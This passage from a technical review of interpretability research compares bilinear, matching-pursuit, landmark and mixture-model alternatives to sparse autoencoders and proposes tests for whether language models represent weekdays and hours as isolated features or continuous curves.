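where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. The simplest such latent squares the projection onto one direction, (w·x)², so it responds equally to both ends of a line. More complex latents add or subtract several squares. The regions where they fire have boundaries such as ellipsoids and hyperboloids. A difference of two squares, for example, is positive when the first direction is strongly present and the second is not. Ordinary latents gain nothing from being combined in this way, because a sum of linear functions is another linear function.

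Within the plane of the weekday circle, one quadratic latent can detect that a text mentions a day, which a ReLU latent can't do. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors in that plane. Then (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² is the squared distance from the circle's centre within the plane, which is the same for every day and zero at the centre.

Dooms and colleagues argue that one latent of this kind is enough to capture a circle. This is true in that the latent identifies the plane, but its coefficient doesn't show which day the text mentions, so an analyst has to project the activation onto the plane to find the day. Representing the position in the coefficients takes two more latents, whose values vary as cos 2θ and sin 2θ, where θ is the day's angle.

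Even then, the latents determine the angle only up to half a turn, because squaring removes the sign. If a latent depends only on the activation's component in the plane of a month circle, it has the same coefficient for January and July, which lie at opposite points. A latent that multiplies this component by other parts of the activation could have different coefficients for the two months, but the autoencoder always gives a whole activation x and its negative −x the same coefficients.

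### Training and reconstruction

The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in the activation. With 1,024 dimensions, the table has over a million entries. The training procedure avoids building it by writing the squared error as

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

where Kᵢⱼ measures the overlap between the matrices of latents i and j. The number of such pairs, and with it the amount of computation, grows with the square of the number of latents. To encourage sparsity, a penalty discourages each latent from spreading its values evenly over a batch. Unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't shrink the coefficients.

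Dooms and colleagues trained three versions with 8,192 latents each, mostly on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model. An "atomic" latent squares one direction. A "composite" latent mixes squares from a shared list of 16,384. Only 0.1% of the mixing weights can be non-zero, so each latent uses about 16 squares on average. A "quadratic" latent has no such limit. The quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic version the highest. Each version is roughly a special case of the next, more flexible one, so this order would be expected whether or not the activations contain curves.

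The bilinear models also did better than a TopK autoencoder on most layers, after a correction for the difference between reconstructing x and reconstructing xxᵀ. However, the TopK model wasn't trained on the products used for scoring, and it could use only 32 latents per activation, while the bilinear models had no fixed limit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that quadratic latents give a better description of the same length.

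Dooms and colleagues also prove that squared latents are far more selective than linear ones when both must exceed the same value. For random activations of length one in 1,024 dimensions, they calculate that (w·x)² exceeds 0.5 about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as w·x does. The squared latent has the stricter threshold here, because its value exceeds 0.5 only when w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71. If both latents fire at the same size of w·x, the squared latent fires twice as often, because it responds to both signs.

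### What the quadratic latents found

Most composite latents needed five dimensions or fewer, and many were close to a single direction. Dooms and colleagues conclude that much of the structure is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. Their hand-picked examples include a cone of years, a set of small clusters for parts of "U.S.", and a latent that places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

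They also show six latents chosen by index rather than appearance, after leaving out two that fire on almost everything. They describe some of the six as mainly linear and the rest as clusters, and none as a smooth curve. This supports the claim that some latents group several dimensions usefully, but it isn't evidence that curves are common. The plots also over-represent activations far from the origin, which makes any shape look more distinct than it is in ordinary text.

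When only the strength of the sparsity penalty differed, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while the subspaces agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. This fits the finding by Bhalla and colleagues that dictionaries share shapes more than individual latents. But good reconstruction alone could explain both results, so the subspace agreement isn't evidence for curves.

About a tenth of the latents fire too widely to be informative. More importantly, Dooms and colleagues haven't yet tested how removing or changing the latents affects the language model's output. They call such tests the most fruitful next step.

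### Choosing directions one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, made a smaller change, keeping the sum of fixed directions but replacing the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses directions one at a time. At each step, it picks the decoder direction on which the remaining activation has the largest projection, then subtracts that projection, which leaves a remainder perpendicular to the direction just chosen. This method keeps the assumption that a network adds features linearly, but drops the assumption that a linear function can read each of them out.

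The design suits hierarchies in which a general concept's direction is perpendicular to those of its special cases, while the special cases overlap with one another. Costa and colleagues report that, on artificial trees of this kind, only their model preserved both the relations within levels and those between them. The design would also suit the recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, where a probe had to remove one symbol before it could read the next.

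Matching pursuit also lets an analyst change the number of active latents after training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders: From Shallow Design to Matching Pursuit* (2025), a companion paper, tested this on DINOv2, a vision model. The error kept falling as the encoder took more steps, whereas the error of ReLU autoencoders plateaued.

The new encoder changes how points on a circle are encoded, but each latent still has one direction. With eight evenly spaced directions, it first picks the one nearest the point and then the one at right angles to that, which reconstructs any point exactly in two steps. An analyst still has to find out which eight latents belong together.

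### Landmarks and regions

SpaDE, the autoencoder that Hindupur and colleagues designed, uses points instead of directions. Each latent has a landmark in activation space and fires when the activation is close enough to it compared with the other landmarks. The coefficients are

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

where wᵢ is the i-th landmark and λ sets how quickly a latent's influence falls with distance. Sparsemax turns these scores into non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, most of them zero. The number of active latents can vary with the input, unlike in TopK.

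Hindupur and colleagues found that single SpaDE latents matched artificial clusters perfectly, including the clusters near the origin that ReLU latents couldn't isolate. The best latents also matched parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and some image classes in DINOv2. But they studied only mutually exclusive categories, and they warn that landmarks may become too specialised, as when SpaDE split a single artificial cluster in two.

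Bhalla and colleagues show why landmarks work poorly when concepts occur together. Suppose an activation is the sum of a point on a weekday circle and a point on a time-of-day circle. A landmark near this activation represents a combination, such as Tuesday at noon, so the landmarks tile the torus formed by the two circles together, rather than either circle alone. With eight positions on each circle, one landmark per combination takes 64 latents, while a dictionary of directions needs 16.

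In their lemma, the two shapes M₁ and M₂ lie in perpendicular subspaces, and the landmarks cover the joint shape to within ε. Every landmark is then at least δ − ε away from M₁, where δ is the smallest length of any point on M₂. For example, if the shapes are a weekday circle and a time-of-day circle, both of radius 1 and centred on the origin, every landmark is at least 1 − ε away from the weekday circle because it also has a time-of-day component. Choosing a subset of the landmarks doesn't remove this second component.

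The lemma wouldn't apply if some texts contained only a weekday, but an activation in a real language model always contains other information. A landmark model could avoid the problem by using a separate set of landmarks for each concept and adding the results. Bhalla and colleagues leave such models to future work.

A mixture of factor analysers divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own local axes. In the version trained by Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, an activation in region k has the form

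x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of the region and the columns of Wₖ are ten local axes. On a circle, each region would cover an arc, with one axis running along it. This is still a tiling, but each tile has a coordinate for the position inside it. The model can give an activation partial membership in several regions, but these are alternative descriptions of the whole activation and not separate concepts to be added together. The argument about landmarks therefore applies to the centres here too, although the local axes can represent some of the other variation.

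Shafran and colleagues trained mixture models with up to 32,000 regions on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered one word in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as films. Neighbouring regions often had related meanings, and several together covered a wider concept such as emotions. Moving an activation towards a region's centre usually steered the output better than using a sparse autoencoder's latents, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and fit to the concept. The mixture models also beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks that involved finding which part of an activation carries a given piece of information.

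The steering results may have little to do with curves. A region's centre is roughly an average of real activations, so moving towards it keeps the result close to activations the model normally produces. Adding a latent's direction does not ensure this. Steering towards the average of a tight cluster would have the same advantage.

### Methods that look for manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues compared SpaDE and the mixture model with sparse autoencoders on Llama. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance and the mixture model about 55%, while every sparse autoencoder in their main analysis explained more than 85%. One would expect this gap if activations are sums of many concepts. But the mixture model is trained to maximise the probability of the data and treats some of the variation as noise, so its training doesn't directly maximise the variance explained. It explained the least variance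 in this comparison, but often did better than sparse autoencoders on the measures Shafran and colleagues used.

| Model | Basic unit | Main evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Direction | Variance explained with few latents |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic function | Error in reconstructing products |
| Matching pursuit | Direction, chosen in sequence | Recovery of hierarchies, falling error |
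| SpaDE | Landmark | Match between latents and categories |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Region with local axes | Localisation and steering |

A method designed to find manifolds may find them whatever the data look like, just as a sparse autoencoder always returns directions. The mixture model assigns ten local axes to every region, whether or not the activations there need them. Most composite latents in the bilinear autoencoder had few dimensions, but latents used many more without the limit on mixing. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that the low-dimensional structure appears only when the model requires it. The number of shapes such a method returns is therefore a poor guide to how common curves are, just as the number of latents is a poor guide to how many atomic features exist.

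Giving up linearity also makes it harder to know whether a method has found the right description. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies data produced from hidden variables by an unknown nonlinear function. Without further assumptions, the data don't determine the individual variables. Under fairly general conditions, one can still separate the variables that two groups of measurements share from those that affect only one group. This result requires the function to be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so two settings of the variables can never produce the same data. Such a function generally can't exist when there are more independently varying variables than data dimensions, so the result doesn't cover superposition.

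If a sparse autoencoder returns seven weekday latents and a bilinear autoencoder returns one latent for their plane, each may be the best description by its own measure. We can learn about the network from this difference only if we score both on the same task, with descriptions of comparable complexity. Dooms and colleagues think the natural way to measure this is description length, which includes the complexity of the learned units as well as their coefficients. They don't report it for their own models.

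## Tests that could tell isolated features from continuous structure

An analyst studying how a model represents the weekdays can make two mistakes. One is to list seven separate features when the model stores a position on a curve, which is the mistake that critics of sparse autoencoders worry about. The other is to report a curve when the model stores seven separate features that happen to lie in order, and methods designed to find manifolds make this mistake more likely. Guarding against both requires tests whose results differ between the two cases, and some idea of what else could produce each result.

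### Curves that come from the method

Most of the curves in this literature first appeared in a PCA plot. PCA uses only the average of the data and the covariance, which measures how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Seven equally common points, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, have a variance of 1/2 along each axis and no correlation between the axes. A complete circle of the same radius has the same covariance, and a bell-shaped cloud can too, so PCA can't distinguish them. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate the problem with a cloud, a set of clusters and the outline of a dinosaur, which all have the same principal components.

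Seven points and a circle have not only the same covariance but also the same average for any polynomial of degree six or less in the two coordinates. A bilinear autoencoder's reconstruction error is a polynomial of degree four, so with any fixed set of latents, its average error is the same on the seven points as on the circle.

PCA can also return waves from data that contain none. Shinn's "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis", the paper Dyer and Kording's article comments on, shows this for signals that vary smoothly in time or space and for signals that are shifted copies of one another. Both are common in recordings of brain activity. Konstantin (2012) gives a simple demonstration in a blog post, using a list of 250 numbers made of 50 random values repeated five times each. Konstantin made 1,000 copies of the list, shifted each by a random amount so that numbers pushed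 off one end came back at the other, and ran PCA on them. The components were sine and cosine waves.

The waves arise for the same reason as those for the months in the account by Karkada and colleagues. After random shifts, the covariance of two positions in the list depends only on the distance between them. *The dominance of large-scale phase dynamics in human cortex* gives a related reason for smooth signals. Differences between neighbouring values approximate a second derivative, and sines and cosines keep their shape when differentiated twice.

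In Konstantin's example, two waves of the same frequency place the copies on a circle according to their shifts. The circle reflects a real loop in the shifts, although nothing in the original list oscillates. A circle of activations may likewise reflect a cyclic order among the inputs even if the model never computes with an angle.

Trajectories are more prone to this problem. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, another blog post, describes loops that researchers found when they ran PCA on snapshots of a neural network during training, and cites a 2018 analysis of random walks as the explanation. If an activation changed at every token by an independent random step in thousands of dimensions, then by direct calculation, the top two components of a long walk would hold 61% and 15% of the variance, and the walk would follow a smooth parabola when plotted on those two components. Searching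 specifically for rotation doesn't help. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a method designed to bring out rotations, has found them in data that had none.

### Surrogate and planted data

Neuroscientists guard against such artefacts by running the whole analysis on both the real data and surrogate data, which match the real data on simpler statistics but are otherwise random. If the surrogates show the structure about as often as the real data do, the simpler statistics are enough to explain it. Elsayed and Cunningham developed such tests in 2017 for claims about populations of neurons, using surrogates that preserve statistics such as correlations across time and between neurons.

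For the weekdays, a surrogate matched on covariance would be a Gaussian cloud in the plane of the circle, with about 22% of its points less than half a radius from the centre. Both a ring with an empty middle and a set of seven clusters would differ clearly from this cloud, so this comparison alone could not tell them apart.

Another null model treats the days as unrelated directions that could appear around a circle in any order. Seven days have 360 possible orders if rotations and mirror images count as the same, and twelve months have about 20 million. Calendar order is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, but isolated features could still lie in order because neighbouring months occur in similar texts.

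A null model for continuity needs the right order and the right covariance, and should lack only the points in between. An analyst could make one as follows:

1. Take real activations from texts that mention no day.
2. In one copy, add a random point from a circle to each activation. In another copy, add one of seven evenly spaced points on the same circle, with the same spread of radius.
3. Train autoencoders on both copies, group the latents, and apply the rule that will decide whether the real weekdays form a curve.
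4. Repeat this with many circles, and count how often the rule reports a curve in each copy.

The counts give the rate of each mistake. The covariances match automatically if the seven points are equally common. If Friday is more common than Tuesday, the points on the circle have to be denser near Friday for the covariances to match. The main weakness is that the planted shapes, unlike real weekdays, are independent of the rest of the text, so the measured error rates may be too low.

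### Ranking candidate shapes

Judging a plot by eye is another source of error. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, replace it with a score. The researcher first chooses a shape and writes down how far apart any two labels should be on it. If y is the fraction of the year that has passed, the distance between two dates on a circle of radius 1 is

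d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)), with δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The method then finds the linear map W, from activations to three dimensions, that best reproduces these distances. On activations left out of the fit, it computes the stress,

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

and the shape with the lowest stress fits best. The seven candidates were a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of clusters in which any two different labels are equally far apart.

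Tiblias and colleagues tested language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on short texts about three people, such as when each of them took a bus. Each text ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The models' representations of dates fitted a circle best. Those of durations fitted a logarithmic line, although the researchers caution that they had chosen logarithmically spaced durations. When the same kind of text ended by asking who was born in spring, clusters fitted best. A model may therefore hold a curve at one token and clusters at another, so a test at a single token can't show which structure the whole network uses.

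To check that the method doesn't fit any shape to any data, the researchers also ran it with randomised labels. In one control, the labels combined an event's duration with its starting day. If the reported logarithms are natural ones, the stress was between 0.07 and 0.11 with the true labels and about 0.6 with the random ones. The fit is therefore real, but the control doesn't rule out isolated features. Suppose each weekday has its own perpendicular direction. A linear map can send seven perpendicular directions to any seven points, including the corners of a heptagon, so new sentences about the same days will still show a perfect circle. Shuffling labels sentence by sentence destroys this circle, even though the features are isolated. A more informative control is to swap whole values, so that every Monday counts as a Thursday, for example. If each day has its own direction, the fit stays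 just as good. If the days lie on a flat circle, the swap ruins the fit, because no linear map of a plane can put the days in an arbitrary order.

The cluster hypothesis also starts at a disadvantage because three dimensions have room for only four equally distant points, which is enough for the seasons but not for the seven days of the week. Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions, but 366 equally distant dates would need 365 dimensions.

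A good fit for dates also doesn't show that the model stores a continuous position within each month. If a model stored only the month, with no trace of the day, and its twelve months sat perfectly on a circle, the stress would be about 0.011, or about 4.5 on the researchers' scale, −log S. The circle's actual scores were worse, at 2.8 for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and 3.1 for the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Real activations are noisy, so the models may still store the day of the year continuously. Computing the stress only for pairs of dates within the same month would test this more directly.

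Rival shapes often had similar scores. Tiblias and colleagues separated them by repeating the comparison on 500 resampled datasets, which can make a small difference statistically reliable but doesn't make it larger. They also consider that a model may have several equally valid geometries and use different ones for different tasks.

### What each test would find

Other tests check whether activations fall between known values. If the seven days are isolated features, activations should cluster at seven angles. If the representation is continuous, they should also appear between those angles when the text refers to a time between two days. The average of cos 7θ, where θ is an activation's angle on the circle, measures this clustering. It is 1 for seven sharp points and 0 for an evenly filled circle.

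The measure can mislead in both directions, because ordinary text leaves gaps even in a continuous circle, and scatter fills the gaps between isolated features. If the rest of the text shifts each activation's angle with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the average for seven isolated days falls to 0.05. Distinguishing that from zero takes about 1,500 activations.

An analyst can also leave a value out and predict it from the others. On a flat circle, Wednesday's position relative to the centre is the sum of Tuesday's and Thursday's divided by 1.25. If the days have perpendicular directions, Wednesday's position can't be predicted from its neighbours. But isolated directions arranged in order would also pass, so the test is more useful for quantities with many values, such as temperature. Leaving out a whole range of temperatures would be a harder test than leaving out every second one,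 because a smooth fit can easily fill small gaps.

As the dictionary grows, it should keep adding latents along a continuous curve, but stop adding them for isolated features once each has one. Neither outcome is decisive, because a Monday latent can keep splitting, for example into Monday in news and Monday in diaries, and Michaud and colleagues found that latents stopped tiling their artificial shells early. Counting only latents that cover different days would help with the splitting, since a latent for Monday in diaries covers the same day as the original Monday latent.

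Researchers could also compare steering along a fitted curve with steering along straight segments that join the same day averages. Both paths pass through the average for every intermediate day, so if the curve worked better, the advantage would have to come from the stretches between the averages.

For a trajectory, the obvious control is to shuffle the stored activations within each text. Shuffling the words themselves would change the activations. But shuffling also destroys smoothness, so a random walk would differ from its shuffled version even though it doesn't rotate. Reversing the order is a better control because it leaves every step the same length and changes only its direction. Let x and y be an activation's coordinates in the plane of the suspected rotation. The average over a text of

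xₜyₜ₊₁ − yₜxₜ₊₁

is positive for anticlockwise turning and negative for clockwise turning. For a steady turn of 15 degrees per token at radius 1, it is 0.26. Reversing the text flips the sign. A random walk has no preferred sign, so its values should average out to about zero over many texts, while a consistent rotation keeps the same sign. The analyst must choose the plane on one set of texts and test it on another, because the plane with the most apparent rotation will usually show some by chance.

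| Test | Isolated features | Continuous structure | Main confound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations between centres | Gaps remain | Gaps fill | Mixtures and scatter fill gaps; ordinary text leaves them | Engels and colleagues, with "very early" and "very late"; clock-time version proposed |
| Predicting left-out values | Fails | Succeeds | Isolated directions may lie in order | Sarfati and colleagues, for means of number lists; version with whole ranges left out proposed |
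| Latents as the dictionary grows | Number stops rising | Number keeps rising | Splitting by context; varying radius halts tiling | Michaud and colleagues, on artificial shapes; Gurnee and colleagues, on character counts |
| Steering along the curve or straight across | Straight path skips intermediate values | Both paths pass through them, if the curve is flat | Fitted curve visits the averages; ripples mimic separate directions | Wurgaft and colleagues; comparison with joined segments proposed |
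| Reordering activations | Jumps, perhaps in a fixed order | Small turns with a consistent sign | Smoothness alone differs from shuffled data | Proposed |
| Planted data with matched covariance | Real data resemble planted points | Real data resemble planted circles | Planted shapes are independent of the text | Proposed |
| Swapping whole labels | Any order fits | Only the true order fits | Isolated directions in one plane also need the true order | Tiblias and colleagues randomised labels; swapping whole values proposed |

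The tests proposed here follow from the confounds and calculations above, not from a particular paper, and other researchers may already have run similar ones.

### A week of hours

Weekdays become a better test case when the text also gives the time. A week has 168 hours, so each hour takes up 2.1 degrees of a circle that represents the week, and 23:00 on Monday is next to 00:00 on Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues' weekday prompts already combine a day with a time.

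Suppose the model stores a continuous position in the week. An hour t on day d then has the angle

φ = 360° · (d + t/24)/7

Alternatively, the model might add a vector for the day to a separate vector for the time, giving an activation of a_d + c_t. The time could lie on a 24-hour circle, but the seven days would still be isolated.

The two accounts differ most at midnight. If the week is represented continuously, the representation should move by about 4% of the circle's radius between 23:30 on Monday and 00:30 on Tuesday, the same as in any other hour. If the days are isolated features, it should jump from Monday to Tuesday. If the seven day vectors lie on the same circle, this jump is 87% of the radius, plus whatever the change in time of day adds.

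A good overall fit could hide this difference. Even if the week is continuous, the seven daily averages explain 93.5% of the variance, so an analyst might conclude that seven features are enough. The evidence of continuity would be in the other 6.5%, because the distance between an activation and its daily average would grow from about 3% of the radius near noon to 44% at midnight. If the model instead adds a day and a time, no such pattern should remain after the analyst subtracts the average effect of each day and each time.

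A gradual mixture is harder to exclude, because the Monday feature might fade during the evening as the Tuesday feature grows, which would remove the jump. If the total strength stays constant, the path is a heptagon with its corners at noon. It turns by 51 degrees at each corner, and its distance from the center falls to 90% of the noon value at midnight. If the radius varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 30%, reliably detecting this 10% difference would take about 140 prompts at noon and 140 at midnight. If the 420 prompts used by Bhalla and colleagues cover the day evenly, only about 35 fall within an hour of midnight, so the test would need more templates.

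The wording of the prompts also matters. In "It's 23:00 on Monday", the last token is the name of the day, so its activation will contain something specific to that word. This could produce a jump at midnight even if a later token has a continuous position. Ending every prompt with the same neutral words and reading the activation there would reduce the problem. Some prompts could also avoid naming the current day, for example "35 hours after noon on Sunday". Everyday language also blurs the boundary between days, since "Monday night" often includes the early hours of Tuesday. A latent that fires from Monday evening until 2 a.m. on Tuesday could be a tile of a continuous week or an isolated feature for Monday night.

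Steering could then test whether the model uses the hours. Suppose a researcher prompts the model for the number of hours until noon on Wednesday, then moves the activation around the week circle without changing anything outside its plane. If later layers read a continuous position, the answer should fall by one hour for every 2.1 degrees. If they read only the day from this plane and the time from elsewhere, it should fall by 24 hours at a time. If steering fails, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may convert the day and time to ordinary numbers before subtracting, as Llama does with months.

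### When both descriptions fit

The heptagon appears only because the total strength of the mixture stays constant. If the Monday and Tuesday coefficients can vary freely, they can follow the circle exactly, as in the two-latent code for a circle. The seven-direction and one-angle accounts then predict the same activations. If they also agree on how later layers respond, they predict the same outputs, and no experiment can choose between them because they describe one mechanism in two coordinate systems. The accounts can also be hard to tell apart for a different reason, which is that the model receives only the seven day names and no activation ever falls between them. Steering can still place an activation there, but the result shows how the network responds to an input it never normally receives.

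One way to choose between coordinate systems is by description length, preferring the one that takes fewer bits in total to record the units themselves, the coefficients and any remaining error. If all 168 hours of the week are equally common, recording one angle to the nearest hour takes log₂ 168, or 7.4 bits. Seven latents also take 7.4 bits, with 2.8 to identify which neighbouring pair is active and 4.6 to give the position between them. The latents need more bits only if the two coefficients are recorded as though they were independent, at 4.6 bits each, which brings the total to 12. The saving therefore comes from knowing how the coefficients are related, and that rule could be added to a sparse autoencoder's description without replacing its latents.

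The number of vectors needed to describe a curve depends on how many dimensions it occupies. Measured from its centre, a flat weekday circle takes two vectors, compared with seven for separate days. But a curve through seven points can ripple through six dimensions, and it would then take six vectors, only one fewer than separate days. The reduction is far larger for the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which lies mostly in six dimensions and replaces 150 separate directions. It is much smaller when the curve is compared with the ten latents that track it. The total size of each description also depends on how precisely its numbers are recorded, so another reasonable choice of precision could reverse a small difference.

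Testing whether a model uses a structure can distinguish some cases that look similar in a plot. When Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the subspaces their method had found, accuracy fell, even when the subspaces had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model's accuracy depends on the subspaces the method found, whatever shape the activations form inside them.

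Testing an operation, such as advancing the day by one, would be more informative than testing noise. Researchers could learn a linear map for this operation using only the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday, then apply it to Friday. If the days lie on a circle in a plane, those two steps determine the rotation, so the map should turn Friday into Saturday. If the days have perpendicular directions, the two steps don't constrain what the map does to Friday, so it should fail. Seven isolated directions in a single plane would also pass this test, so researchers would still need the hourly steering test to distinguish them from a continuous circle.
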